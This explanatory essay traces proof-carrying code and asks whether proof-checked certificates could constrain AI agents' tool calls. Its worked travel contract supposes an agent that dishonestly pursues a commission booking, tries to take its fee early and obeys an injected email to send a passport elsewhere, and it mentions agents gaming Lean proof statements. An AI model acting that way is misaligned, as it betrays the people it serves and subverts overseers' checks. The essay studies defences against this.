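# Why proof-carrying code did not spread, and whether certified AI agents would fare differently

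## How proof-carrying code works and how far it spread

Proof-carrying code (PCC) lets a computer accept a program from an unknown source. The program arrives with a formal proof that it obeys a safety rule, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. George Necula and Peter Lee of Carnegie Mellon University introduced the method in 1996, in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*. The work won prizes, and researchers in the United States and Europe studied the method for more than ten years, but the makers of mainstream operating systems, browsers and app stores never required such proofs.

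The reasons PCC did not spread now matter for AI agents as well. An AI agent is an AI model with software that lets it use tools, for example to send a payment, change a file or run a program. The owner of the bank account or server on which an agent acts is in roughly the same position as an operating system designer in 1996 faced with a stranger's program. The owner could ask for a certificate, which is data that lets a machine check a stated property of the action without redoing the search for a proof. Whether asking for certificates would fare better than PCC did depends on what went wrong with PCC, and understanding that requires knowing how PCC works.

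### The problem in 1996

A processor executes machine code, a sequence of numeric instructions that each perform one small operation, such as loading a word from memory, adding two numbers or jumping to another point in the program. Machine code does not specify which parts of memory a program may access. The kernel, the core program of an operating system, keeps programs apart. It controls memory and devices and runs with full privileges, so a mistake in the kernel can overwrite anything on the machine, while a mistake in an ordinary program mostly harms that program.

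There are still good reasons to run a stranger's code inside the kernel. The usual example is a packet filter, a small routine that inspects each incoming packet of network data and decides whether a given application should receive it. If the filter runs inside the kernel, the machine does not have to switch to the application for packets the application would discard.

Programs that travel over a network raise the same difficulty. Researchers of the time called them mobile agents, and *Security for Mobile Agents*, also from 1996, models them as code that runs in interpreters on networked computers. Necula and Lee, the inventors of PCC, adopted the word. They mention "distributed, untrusted agents" when they discuss Java, and a paper they published in 1998 presents PCC as a way to make "untrusted agents" safe. By "agents" they meant programs that move from one machine to another, not artificial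 intelligence.

*Lectures on Proof-Carrying Code* (Lee, 2004) describes several options that a host receiving unknown code had before PCC. The host could rely on a signature, which ties the code to a person or company but doesn't show what the code does. It could monitor the program as it ran, which slowed the program down. It could accept only programs in a restricted language such as Java's bytecode, which required a verifier plus an interpreter or compiler. Or it could run a theorem prover, a program that searches for proofs, on the code it received. PCC also requires a proof, but the party that wrote the code has to find it.

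### From the safety policy to execution

A formal proof is a chain of formulas in which each one is either a permitted assumption or follows from earlier ones by a rule from a fixed list. It includes even the steps that mathematicians normally leave for a trained reader to supply, so a short program called a proof checker can confirm that every step is allowed. Checking a proof requires no ingenuity or long search, although finding one may.

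In proof-carrying code, the producer supplies the code and its proof, and the consumer (originally the kernel) checks the proof before letting the code run.

The consumer first publishes a safety policy. In Necula and Lee's version, the policy has three parts. The first is a procedure that reads machine code and computes a logical formula, the verification condition, which is true only if the code is safe. The second is the list of rules that a proof may use. The third is the precondition, which states what is true whenever the consumer starts the code, such as which register contains a valid memory address. A policy may also include a postcondition, which must hold when the code finishes. One kernel could publish several policies, each for a different service. A policy could also cover more than memory safety, for example by requiring a program to release every lock it acquires or by forbidding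 arithmetic on the integers that represent open files.

The producer then compiles the program, computes the verification condition, proves it, and packs the code and proof into one file. *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) calls this stage certification. The producer does this once per program, away from the consumer's machine, and so can use slow tools or human help.

In the next stage, validation, the consumer recomputes the verification condition from the code it received, so it does not have to trust the producer about what needed proving. Its proof checker then confirms that the enclosed proof is a valid proof of exactly that formula. If the check succeeds, the consumer moves to the last stage, execution, and runs the machine code as often as needed, with no run-time checks for anything the proof already covers.

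Necula and Lee define safety using an imaginary processor that behaves like the real one except that it tests every memory access first. Before a load it tests a predicate `rd(a)`, which is true when the program may read address `a`. Before a store it tests `wr(a)`, which is true when the program may write there. If a test fails, the imaginary processor has no next step and gets stuck. A program is safe if the imaginary processor never gets stuck running it. Their safety theorem guarantees that if the verification condition has a valid proof and the code starts in a state that satisfies the precondition, the imaginary processor never gets stuck, and the postcondition is true at the end of any run that finishes. The real processor can therefore skip the tests, because they would all succeed.

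*A formally verified compiler back-end* (2009) explains that PCC supplies evidence only that compiled code meets some specification, such as memory safety, and does not try to establish that the code means the same as the source program. PCC does not show that a program does what its author intended, so a packet filter with a valid safety proof can still select the wrong packets.

### A worked example

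Necula and Lee illustrate the method with a small service they call "somewhat contrived". A kernel keeps a table with one entry for each user process. Each entry has two adjacent eight-byte memory words, a tag and a data word. A process may install its own machine code in the kernel to work on its entry. The code may read both words of that entry, but it may never write the tag, and it may write the data word only if the tag is not zero. It may not touch any other entry, and it must leave certain reserved registers alone.

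When the kernel starts the code, register `r0` holds the address of the tag, so the data word sits at `r0 + 8`. Write `mem(a)` for the word stored at address `a`, `∧` for "and", and `⇒` for "implies". The precondition is then

`r0 is a valid 64-bit value ∧ rd(r0) ∧ rd(r0 + 8) ∧ (mem(r0) ≠ 0 ⇒ wr(r0 + 8))`

The last part of the precondition allows code to write the data word only if the tag is not zero, and no part allows it to write the tag. The postcondition is `true` because the kernel's designer requires nothing of the final state.

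The producer's program has seven instructions and adds one to the data word if the tag allows it. Computing the verification condition means starting at the last instruction and working backwards, finding what must be true just before each instruction for the rest of the program to run safely. The table lists the instructions in that order and leaves out one part that is trivially true.

| Line | Instruction | Effect | What must hold before it |
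|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | `RET` | return to the kernel | `true` |
| 6 | `STQ r0, 0(r1)` | write `r0` to the address in `r1` | `wr(r1)` |
| 5 | `BEQ r2, L1` | jump to line 7 if `r2` is zero | `r2 ≠ 0 ⇒ wr(r1)` |
| 4 | `ADDQ r0, 1, r0` | add 1 to `r0` | `r2 ≠ 0 ⇒ wr(r1)` |
| 3 | `LDQ r2, -8(r1)` | load the tag into `r2` | `rd(r1 − 8) ∧ (mem(r1 − 8) ≠ 0 ⇒ wr(r1))` |
| 2 | `LDQ r0, 8(r0)` | load the data word into `r0` | `rd(r0 + 8) ∧ rd(r1 − 8) ∧ (mem(r1 − 8) ≠ 0 ⇒ wr(r1))` |
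| 1 | `ADDQ r0, 8, r1` | put the data word's address in `r1` | `rd(r0 + 8) ∧ rd(r0 + 8 − 8) ∧ (mem(r0 + 8 − 8) ≠ 0 ⇒ wr(r0 + 8))` |

Each kind of instruction has its own mechanical rule for changing the condition. A store adds the requirement that its address be writable. A load adds the requirement that its address be readable and, in the rest of the condition, replaces the register it fills with the contents of that address. An addition replaces the register it changes with the sum, so whatever must be true of `r1` after line 1 must be true of `r0 + 8` before it. A conditional jump produces one requirement for each path it can take. Line 4 leaves the condition unchanged because no requirement from a later line mentions `r0`.

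The full verification condition states that, for every value of `r0` and all possible memory contents, the precondition implies the formula in the bottom row. The proof must establish three parts of that formula. The first, `rd(r0 + 8)`, appears verbatim in the precondition. For `rd(r0 + 8 − 8)`, the proof shows that `r0 + 8 − 8` equals `r0`, then takes `rd(r0)` from the precondition. Because machine arithmetic wraps around at 2 to the power 64, this equality holds only if `r0` started as a valid 64-bit value, which is why the first part of the precondition requires that. For the remaining part, the proof assumes that the tag is not zero, uses the same equality to turn `mem(r0 + 8 − 8) ≠ 0` into `mem(r0) ≠ 0`, and applies the last part of the precondition to obtain `wr(r0 + 8)`.

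The program is deliberately awkward. It loads the data word before testing the tag, overwrites the register that held the tag's address, and reaches the tag by counting back from the data word. Compilers and expert programmers do such things for speed, and Necula and Lee wanted to show that they do not hinder the proof. Their theorem prover found the proof automatically, and their checker, about five pages of C code, validated it in 1.4 milliseconds.

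### What an attacker can change

The scheme uses no signatures, and an attacker could tamper with the file in transit. The example shows why this does not harm the kernel.

Suppose an attacker deletes line 5, the test of the tag, so that the program always writes. The consumer recomputes the verification condition and gets `wr(r0 + 8)` with no "if" in front of it. The enclosed proof establishes a different formula, so validation fails. The attacker cannot write a valid proof of the new formula, because the precondition grants no permission to write when the tag is zero. If the attacker instead changes line 6 to store eight bytes further on, in the tag of the neighbouring entry, the condition requires permission to write at `r0 + 16`, which the precondition never mentions.

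Tampering with the proof does not help an attacker either. The checker rejects the proof if any step breaks a rule or if the conclusion is not the formula that the consumer computed. If an attacker replaces both the code and the proof and the checker accepts them, the new program obeys the policy.

Some changes do go undetected. If the attacker makes line 4 add 100 where the producer's program added 1, the verification condition stays the same, the old proof is still valid, and the kernel runs the altered program. This doesn't violate the kernel's policy, which restricts where the code may write but not what it writes. Necula and Lee acknowledge that tampering can escape detection, but only if the altered code still respects the policy. A user who wants to be sure of receiving the program the producer wrote needs either a signature as well or a much stricter policy.

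### Programs with loops

A single backward pass works only if every jump in the program goes forward. A loop would make the calculation repeat forever. To prevent this, the producer has to supply a loop invariant, a statement that holds each time the loop repeats, for each loop in the program.

Necula works through a function that sums a list whose elements are integers or pairs of integers. The loop invariant is that one register holds a well-formed list of this type and another holds an integer. The verification condition has two parts. One requires the invariant to hold when execution first reaches the loop. The other requires each iteration to preserve the invariant, and the invariant to imply the postcondition when the list runs out. A dishonest producer gains nothing by supplying a false invariant, because the proof must also establish the invariant.

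Honest producers have the harder task. Necula and Lee tried one program with a loop, a 39-instruction routine that computes a checksum for network packets, and had to write the loop invariant by hand. They described the need for invariants as the main obstacle to generating proofs automatically.

### How far it spread

The early evidence was good. Necula and Lee wrote four packet filters by hand in the assembly language of the DEC Alpha processor. Their policy let a filter read only the packet and a small scratch area, and write only to the scratch area. It also required every jump to go forward, which guarantees that the filter finishes. At first, the programmers had to supply some facts about arithmetic to their theorem prover, which they called "admittedly a toy". The prover stored these facts and eventually found most proofs in 5 to 10 seconds without assistance. Checking each filter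 took 0.8 to 2.4 milliseconds, and the filters ran faster than versions made safe by the three other methods they tested.

Necula and Lee's work on PCC won the Best Paper Award in 1996 at OSDI, a leading operating systems conference. Ten years later SIGOPS, the professional society for operating systems research, added it to its Hall of Fame. The citation describes PCC as a general approach for "relocating trust in a system" from the component to a proof checker. In 2007 Necula also won the programming-languages society's award for the most influential paper of the 1997 POPL conference (SIGPLAN, *Most Influential POPL Paper Award*).

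Nor did the research stop at prizes. Heriot-Watt University's *PCC Reading List* (2007), compiled for a course on formal methods, supplies the entries for 2000 to 2004 in this outline:

- 1996: Necula and Lee present PCC and the packet filters in October.
- 1997: Necula presents the underlying theory at POPL in January.
- 1998: Greg Morrisett and three colleagues publish typed assembly language, which adds type declarations to low-level code so that a checker can confirm its safety.
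- 1999 to 2005: Andrew Appel leads a project on Foundational PCC, a variant meant to shrink what the consumer has to trust. According to Princeton University's *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code*, the main money came from the US defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation.
- 2000: Christopher Colby, Lee and Necula describe a system that turns Java programs into Intel machine code with proofs attached. Its compiler was Special J, and a start-up, Cedilla Systems, tried to make a business of the technology.
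- 2002: The ConCert project applies certified code to grid computing, so that people can lend their computers to strangers' programs.
- 2004: The Mobile Resource Guarantees project attaches proofs of resource limits to downloaded programs.
- 2005: MOBIUS, a project with European Commission funding, starts in September and runs for 48 months. MOBIUS's *Scenarios for Proof-Carrying Code* (2006) was one of its early reports.

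PCC failed to spread, however, in the sense that no mainstream operating system, browser or app store requires outside developers to attach a general formal proof that their code obeys a policy of the platform's choosing. Such a negative is hard to document, but Linux comes close to a test case, because its kernel accepts small programs from outside in a format called eBPF, a descendant of the packet filters of the 1990s. In 2021 Nelson, Wang and Torlak, in *A proof-carrying approach to building correct and flexible BPF verifiers*, proposed using PCC for eBPF, the same job Necula and Lee first gave it in the 1990s, because the kernel's own verifier had turned out to contain bugs that could let malicious programs through. Fink's *Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF* (2026) reports that the kernel still both finds the safety argument and checks it, under strict limits of time and memory. Fink's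 own proof-carrying design is a conference proposal, and *Keel* (2026), a proof checker for the kernel that comes with a proof of its own correctness, is a research system.

In September 1998, Dave Wragg argued on the Linux kernel mailing list that proof-carrying code (PCC) was unlikely to help with traditional kernel programming, because kernels consist mostly of C and one cannot in general prove that C programs do nothing dangerous. His forecast has held up rather well, but his reasoning goes too far. No method can decide the safety of every program, but a producer needs a proof for only one, and can add a run-time check where it cannot complete the proof. PCC's inventors, Necula and Lee, listed the automation of proofs among the most serious obstacles to wide use and warned that proofs can, in principle, grow exponentially with the size of the program. Necula added that if PCC were to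 protect, say, small programs downloaded from the web, every consumer's checker would have to adopt the same logic.

Under a broader definition, PCC did spread, but under other names. Necula's later textbook chapter, also titled *Proof-Carrying Code*, defines it as untrusted code that contains information meant to make verification easier. By that definition, the verifiers of Java and of Microsoft's comparable CLI platform are PCC, because they rely on type declarations inside the program. So is Sun's KVM, a small version of Java's virtual machine, which also requires loop invariants. These systems reached far more users than any packet filter from Carnegie Mellon. Princeton University also traces Iris, a framework for proving programs correct, back to Foundational PCC. SIGPLAN gave the paper that introduced Iris its influence award in 2025.

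The broad definition fits poorly with the original argument. Necula and Lee presented Java as a rival, and objected that its type information could express only a few basic types, not a rule like the one about tags and data words. A Java verifier checks one rule that Java's designers fixed in advance, whereas PCC was supposed to let each consumer write its own. How well the more favorable reading holds up depends on whether the schemes that found users still let consumers write their own rules or gave that up to attract users.

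## What would be certified about an AI agent

PCC certified a simple object, a fixed sequence of machine instructions whose exact effects the processor's manual defined.

An AI agent has no single part that corresponds to the program certified in proof-carrying code. Its model is a neural network, a large arithmetic function whose behaviour depends on numbers, called parameters, that are set during training. Ordinary software around the model feeds it text and carries out its tool calls, which are requests to do something outside the agent, such as sending a payment or a file. A certificate could cover the model's behaviour, the surrounding software, or each tool call separately, and these would require very different proofs.

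### The model's own behaviour

Researchers in neural network verification prove statements about trained networks. A typical statement is that for every input in a defined set, the outputs stay within stated bounds. For an image classifier the usual property is robustness. Write `x0` for an image, `c` for its correct class, and `f_j(x)` for the score that the network gives class `j` on input `x`. Robustness to changes of size `ε` means:

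`for every x that differs from x0 by at most ε in each pixel, f_c(x) > f_j(x) for every other class j`

Nobody can test all these images one by one, so a verifier has to reason about the whole set. In the main technique, bound propagation, the verifier starts with the range of each input and works out, layer by layer, a range that must contain each later value.

In a toy example, a network has one input `x` between −1 and 1, two hidden units `a = max(0, x)` and `b = max(0, −x)`, and the output `a + b`. Each hidden unit lies between 0 and 1, so the verifier computes a range of 0 to 2 for the output. The true maximum is 1, because `a` and `b` are never both positive, but the verifier misses this because it tracks their ranges separately. It has therefore not yet proved or refuted the property that the output never exceeds 1.5.

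A second technique, branch and bound, closes such gaps. The verifier splits the problem, here at `x = 0`, and repeats the calculation on each half. When `x` is at least 0, `b` is 0 and the output is at most 1. The other half works the same way, which completes the proof. In the worst case, every hidden unit of this kind needs its own split, so a network with `n` of them produces `2^n` cases. Verifiers therefore run out of time on hard problems.

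An annual competition gives a fair picture of what the tools can attempt. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report 8 teams and 25 benchmarks. A year later, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list 13 tools and 30 benchmarks. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. Some of the 2026 benchmarks were:

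| Benchmark | Parameters | Property |
|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | The class stays the same when anything from one pixel to all 150,528 input values may change |
| ViT, two small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The class stays the same when every pixel may shift by 1/255 |
| ACAS Xu, collision advice for aircraft | 13,000 | Ten rules about the advice, over ranges of five inputs |
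| safeNLP, a sentence classifier | 4,000 | Every point in a box of encoded sentences gets the same label |
| cersyve, safety certificates for controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | The controlled system stays within its safety limits |

These are the sizes of the problems set, and a tool may fail on many of them. Ladner and colleagues report how often proofs succeed on networks trained with the aim of making them provable. On a standard collection of small photographs, with pixel changes of up to 2/255, one network classified 83.54% of images correctly, and the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, could certify 66.04%. With changes of up to 8/255, a network of the same design classified 57.19% correctly, and the tool certified 35.49%. Across six such networks, 2,994 of 60,000 proof attempts were still unfinished after 1,000 seconds.

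The transformer benchmark is the most relevant to AI agents, because language models are also transformers. It uses networks cut down to two or three layers, since full-sized ones are so hard to verify. The language models that run agents have billions of parameters.

The properties these tools verify concern the network's own numbers, such as whether the highest score stays the highest. That may be a larger obstacle than the network's size, since the tools improve every year. Nobody has a formula over a language model's inputs and outputs that captures "the agent does not mislead the customer", which depends on what the customer knows and what is true.

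The safeNLP benchmark attempts to bring verification closer to language. One of its two tasks is to recognise when a person is asking whether they are talking to a robot. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network with 128 hidden units classifies the list. For each sentence, the benchmark uses the smallest box that contains the encodings of a set of misspelt and reworded versions. A successful proof establishes that the small network gives the right label everywhere in that box. The proof does not cover the language model that did the encoding, new rewordings that fall outside the box, or the chatbot's reply.

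Verification does cover behaviour over time in one kind of case. The cersyve benchmark tests whether a controlled system, starting from any permitted state, satisfies its safety constraints and stays in the region where it can keep satisfying them. This can be proved because the designers also supply the equations of the controlled system, which has between two and six state variables. There are no such equations for the environment of an agent that reads email and buys things.

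A processor's integer arithmetic is exact, so PCC's proofs could follow it precisely. Many network verifiers reason about exact real numbers, but the deployed network rounds its numbers, and different software rounds differently. To make results reproducible, the competition's organisers had to specify which version of the software would run the networks. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the answer in borderline cases still depends on the implementation.

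The verdicts are also not yet certificates. A tool that reports a violation must supply an input that demonstrates it, which the organisers test, but their rules require no comparable evidence from a tool that reports that a property holds. Verifiers are complicated programs, so the organisers include benchmarks with known answers to catch faulty ones. Researchers at Stony Brook University built the 2026 runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with an AI coding agent. A certificate in the PCC sense would give the consumer a proof that a small checker could confirm without trusting any of this code.

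### The software around the model

PCC in its original form could have handled the software around the model. This software is ordinary code, such as the loop that calls the model, the store that holds the passwords, and the routine that sends a payment. The programming language defines what the code does, so a producer could prove, for example, that the payment routine records every payment before sending it.

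Such a proof is worth having because any scheme that checks an agent's actions depends on the checking software being correct. But the proof shows only that the software carries out the model's requests correctly, so a bug-free payment routine will still pay a fraudster if the model's request names one as the recipient.

### Single actions and Proof-Carrying Contracts

This leaves the requests themselves. The most developed proposal for certifying them is *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, October 2026), which requires an agent to prove, before each tool call, that the call cannot break an agreed set of conditions. The paper presents this as an extension of PCC, with the agent as the producer and a program called the Airlock as the consumer.

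The parties first write a contract in a formal language. It describes the possible states of whatever the contract covers, such as money committed, bookings made and documents disclosed. A condition `C` on those states must always hold. The contract also specifies which part of the state the agent may see, called its view, and which tools the agent may use.

Each tool comes with a model, a mathematical description of what the tool can do. The relation `D(i, s, s′)` is true when calling the tool with input `i` in state `s` could lead to state `s′`. It covers the states passed through during the call, every answer an outside service might give, and any unrelated changes that could happen during the call. The model must include every state that can occur, though it may also include some that never do.

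When the agent requests a call, the Airlock works out the obligation, which is the statement that the agent has to prove. For input `i` and view `v`, it is:

`for every active state s that matches the view v and satisfies C: at least one s′ satisfies D(i, s, s′), and every s′ that satisfies D(i, s, s′) also satisfies C`

The agent sees only part of the state, so the proof must hold for every state the agent cannot rule out. At least one `s′` is required because a description that allowed no outcomes would make the claim about every outcome vacuously true, and the Airlock would then run a call that nobody had described.

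The agent writes its proof in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant in which a small program called the kernel checks each step. It may use any prover to find the proof, including another AI model. As in PCC, the party that checks the proof also computes the statement to be proved. Ciliberto and colleagues mention a case from another Lean system in which AI agents changed the notation so that they could submit valid proofs of something trivial. To prevent this, Ciliberto and colleagues build the statement from the contract's own definitions, where the agent cannot change it.

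The world may change while the agent looks for a proof. The Airlock therefore repeatedly runs a background control step that reads the current state and can correct it or end the contract. With each request, the agent specifies a number `n`, and its proof must hold for every state that up to `n` control steps could produce. If more than `n` steps run before the call can start, the request expires.

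If the kernel accepts the proof in time, the Airlock runs the call. If the kernel rejects the proof, the agent only receives an error message and may try again. The agent runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can affect the outside world only through the contract's tools.

### The travel contract

Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate the scheme with a family whose agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The conditions are that spending commitments, including fees, never exceed 2,000 EUR, that the passport goes only to the consulate, and that every booked hotel has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. In symbols:

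`spent ≤ 2000 ∧ disclosed ⊆ {consulate} ∧ rating(h) ≥ 7 for every booked hotel h`

No formula can determine whether a hotel is good, so the parties appoint an expert, in this case an AI model that uses a fixed prompt to rate hotels from photographs and reviews. The Airlock also holds the agency's 300 EUR fee in escrow, separate from the travel budget.

The agency's agent is not entirely honest, and it first tries to book the Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission, for 260 EUR. The records contain no rating for the hotel, so the obligation is false and no proof of it can succeed. The agent then asks the expert for a rating and gets 5. It asks again and gets 5 again, because the Airlock stores the first answer. Any booking at the Belvedere would now require a proof that 5 is at least 7, so the Airlock would reject it at any price.

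The Hotel Aurora gets a rating of 8, and the agent asks to book it for 900 EUR. Suppose the booking tool's description allows two results. If the records stay the same, the conditions still hold because they held before. If the records gain the booking and its full price, spending rises from 0 to 900 EUR, which is within the limit of 2,000 EUR, the rating is high enough, and the passport has not been sent anywhere. The proof covers both cases, so the Airlock makes the booking.

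That leaves 1,100 EUR for two nights. Two bookings at 500 EUR each bring the total to 1,900, and the agent can prove the obligation for both. If the last one cost 700 EUR instead, the total would be 2,100 and the agent could not prove the obligation. A simpler rule, a fixed limit of 600 EUR a night, would also protect the budget, since three nights would cost at most 1,800, but it would have rejected the 900 EUR booking even though the whole trip was affordable. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that their obligation is the most permissive safe rule, given the tool descriptions and what the agent can see.

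Later the agent downloads an email that tells it to send the passport to an unknown address, and the agent tries to do so. The Airlock cannot recognise a malicious email, but the call fails because the address is not the consulate's. The agent also tries to collect the 300 EUR early. The payout tool requires a proof that all three nights are booked and the visa granted, but the visa is still pending. Once both conditions can be proved, the Airlock releases the money without asking the family. If the visa is refused or 30 days pass, the family gets the money back.

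### What the theorems guarantee

The central theorem is that `C` holds at every instant from the start of the contract until it closes, whatever requests and proofs the agent submits. This follows by induction, because the contract starts in a state that satisfies `C`, each control step preserves `C`, and a tool call runs only with a proof that it preserves `C` too.

Other theorems build on this. A contract in the standard form can end in at most one of three ways: it never starts, it settles after the agent proves the goal, or the control step terminates it. If the contract has a deadline, settlement or termination begins by then. With further assumptions, the guarantee covers events in the world as well as the Airlock's records, and it holds for every agent, including a hostile one.

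There are seven assumptions:

| Assumption | What it requires | How it could fail in the travel contract |
|---|---|---|
| Sound checking | The checker accepts only valid proofs | A bug lets through a proof that 5 is at least 7 |
| Coverage | The tool descriptions include everything the tools can do to the state | One call books two nights, but the description allows only one |
| Initialization and control | The contract starts in compliance, and control steps preserve it | The contract starts with 2,300 EUR already committed |
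| Execution integrity | The Airlock runs exactly the call whose proof it checked | Someone changes the amount after the check |
| Fidelity | The records remain true of the world | A hotel charges more than the recorded amount |
| Adequacy | Compliant records imply the protection the parties wanted | The contract omits something the family cares about |
| Isolation | The agent can act only through the Airlock | The agent has a credit card of its own |

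The scheme's main attraction is that none of the seven requires the agent to be honest or competent. Most concern software that the parties or their suppliers could inspect and test. Adequacy depends on how well the parties write the contract, a problem large enough to need separate treatment.

Fidelity is the one that has no real counterpart in PCC, because it depends on companies that have not signed the contract. Ciliberto and colleagues work through it for payments. The Airlock records the maximum amount of each payment before it asks the payment provider to issue it. For payment `j`, let `r_j` be the recorded amount, `u_j` the limit that the provider sets and `a_j` the amount charged. If

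`a_j ≤ u_j ≤ r_j`

holds for every payment, then total charges cannot exceed the recorded total, which the contract keeps within 2,000 EUR. The inequality between `u_j` and `r_j` follows from the Airlock's own routine. The one between `a_j` and `u_j` is up to the provider. Suppose a hotel adds 40 EUR in local tax and the provider lets the charge through. The records still show 900 EUR and every proof remains valid, but the family has paid 940. Where a provider is known to allow such overruns, the routine has to record the limit plus the overrun.

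The theorems also don't guarantee that the trip gets booked. If the agent never finds an acceptable proof, it does nothing, and the contract ends with a refund.

Ciliberto and colleagues have formalized their definitions and proofs in Lean and published the code. They report no deployment or performance test, but they list what a test should measure, including whether agents find proofs before requests expire, how much useful work gets done, and how the scheme's cost compares with that of other safeguards. The mathematics is sound, but the scheme's practical value will be unknown until someone runs such a test.

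### Two other proposals from 2026

Two papers from June 2026 also borrow from PCC. One involves a real proof, and the other uses the word "proof" for something else.

*Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) proposes that an agent attach a short cryptographic proof to each important action. The operator writes the policy as a logical formula, and a compiler turns the formula into arithmetic in which 0 stands for true and any positive number for false. An equation `t = t′` becomes `(t − t′)²`, which is 0 only if the two sides are equal. "And" becomes addition, because a sum of non-negative numbers is 0 only if all of them are. "Or" becomes multiplication, because a product is 0 if any factor is.

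Suppose a company's policy is that an invoice payment must equal the sum of two items and must go to supplier 17 or supplier 42. The policy becomes

`(amount − item1 − item2)² + (payee − 17)² × (payee − 42)²`

A payment of 900 for items of 850 and 50, sent to supplier 42, gives 0. The same payment to supplier 43 gives 26² × 1², or 676, so it fails. The agent proves to the receiving system that it has data for which the result is 0. The receiving system can check this proof without repeating the calculation and, in some versions, without seeing private data such as the individual items. The guarantee rests on cryptographic assumptions and allows a small, stated chance of error.

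The certificate consists of the proof, the action, the public data needed to check it, and identifiers for the policy, the compiler version and the proof system's settings. This fits the ordinary PCC pattern but differs from Proof-Carrying Contracts in what the proof covers. Gabbay's formula covers the proposed action and its accompanying data. It covers the action's possible consequences only if whoever writes the policy describes them in the formula. Gabbay also warns that a certificate cannot show that the policy was wise or the compiler free of bugs. Gabbay's paper sets out the mathematics and leaves implementation and benchmarks to ongoing and future work.

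*Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (Wang, 2026) proposes a common record, across agent systems, of who authorized an action and what happened. The same action, such as publishing a file, may appear as a typed command in one system and as a tool call in another. Wang's system evaluates the action before it runs, opens a record, notes the agent's assumptions, waits for human approval if the rules require it, and stores the outcome. The resulting "certificate" contains a description of the action, receipts from the software, any approvals, and enough material to replay the decision.

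None of this proves that the action obeys a rule. If a manager approves a fraudulent payment, the record will still be complete. Some of the supported systems can only observe, so the record comes after the action. Ciliberto and colleagues likewise describe this kind of "proof" as evidence, as opposed to a checked derivation.

Wang's own experiment shows that the "proof" plays no part in deciding whether an action may go ahead, whereas in PCC the proof decides whether the code may run. Wang replayed 24 scenarios on four types of agent system, for a total of 96 cases. The full system chose the intended response (allow, simulate first, require approval or block) every time, while a set of fixed rules did so in 58.3% of cases. When Wang removed the component that protects the integrity of the records, the records no longer passed the stability check, but the system still chose the right response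 in every case. The perfect score is also weak evidence, since Wang withholds the scenarios and the exact thresholds. A record like this may be very useful to an auditor, but it is not a certificate in the sense that matters here.

### The closest match to PCC, and what a model update does

The software around the model is the same kind of object that PCC certified, but certifying it does not constrain the agent's choices. Of the things that do constrain them, a single tool call is the most similar to what PCC certified. It works like a one-instruction program, with the contract as the safety policy and the tool's description in place of the processor's manual. The proof obligation has the same mathematical form as Necula's verification condition, which is the weakest requirement on the starting state that guarantees a safe result.

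Certifying an agent's calls differs from PCC in two ways. A processor does what its manual describes, apart from rare faults, but a description of a hotel's booking service is a guess about how someone else's business works. PCC also needed only one proof per program, however many times the consumer ran it, while an agent needs a new proof for every call.

That last feature becomes an advantage when the model changes, as AI models often do. A certificate about a model's behaviour covers only particular parameters, so the old proof no longer applies after retraining. Even an update that leaves behaviour unchanged can be a problem. Relusplitter, one of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe, rewrites a network into one that gives the same outputs but is harder to verify. The property still holds for the new network, but the verifier has to start again and may not finish.

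A certificate for the surrounding software remains valid when the model changes, as long as the code stays the same. Certificates for single actions are affected even less. The obligation in Proof-Carrying Contracts doesn't mention the agent, and Ciliberto and colleagues show that, if the agent is properly isolated, replacing it requires no new argument about the tools. A new model may be better or worse at finding proofs, which affects how much work gets done but not whether the conditions hold. Changes outside the agent matter more. If a payment provider changes its rules, for example, someone has to re-examine every contract that relied on the old ones. Gabbay's certificates also don't depend on the model that proposed the action, though they do depend on the policy, the compiler and the proof system. Wang's records remain readable after an update, but they describe only what earlier versions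 did.

A model update can still disrupt a contract by changing the expert it relies on. The family and the travel agency agreed to have hotels rated by a particular AI model with a particular prompt. If the company that runs the model withdraws it before the 30 days are over, the parties lose the procedure they agreed on, and the model's successor might give the Belvedere a 7.

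## Writing the rule that the certificate proves

A proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes a formula, but not that the formula expresses what the consumer wanted, so a certificate is only as good as the safety policy behind it. PCC's inventors left the policy to the consumer, and in practice the policies stayed simple. AI agents can do harm in far more ways than a packet filter can, and researchers disagree about whether anyone can write formal rules against the harms that worry them most.

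### What PCC policies covered

In practice, PCC policies covered memory, as in the 1996 packet filters, and types. The 2000 Java compiler produced proofs that a program is type-safe, meaning it never treats one kind of data as another, such as a number as a memory address.

Necula and Lee wrote that "with some ingenuity" a policy designer could also control a program's use of resources. They sketched a policy for locks, based on their kernel table of tags and data words. The tag becomes a semaphore, a marker that only one program can hold at a time. The code must take the semaphore in one uninterruptible step before it writes the data word, and a postcondition requires it to release the semaphore before it returns.

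To make this short sketch work, the designer would have to add the new step to the imaginary processor, write the rule that turns it into part of the verification condition, and make permission to write depend on holding the semaphore. Someone would then have to show that the safety theorem still holds. Necula and Lee stayed with memory safety to keep their presentation simple.

They also had to decide how much of the processor to describe. They thought a complete description of the DEC Alpha would be extremely complex and hard to trust, so they left out caches, timing and interrupts. A proof under their policy therefore does not show whether a program could reveal information through its timing.

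Richer policies found few users, probably because each consumer had to write its own. That took knowledge of both logic and the machine, and the consumer got nothing back until producers supplied proofs. Producers needed a policy that many consumers shared, because if ten kernels published ten different policies, a producer might need ten proofs for the same program. The two sides could negotiate a policy instead, but the consumer would then have to judge whether a stranger's proposed policy was strong enough, which takes much the same skill as writing one.

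Type safety avoided both problems, because Java had one rule for everybody and the compiler supplied what the verifier needed without effort from the programmer. Few consumers wanted a custom rule badly enough to write it down. This explanation is an inference based on which systems found users, and other barriers, such as the effort of producing proofs, also discouraged adoption.

### Provable safety for AI

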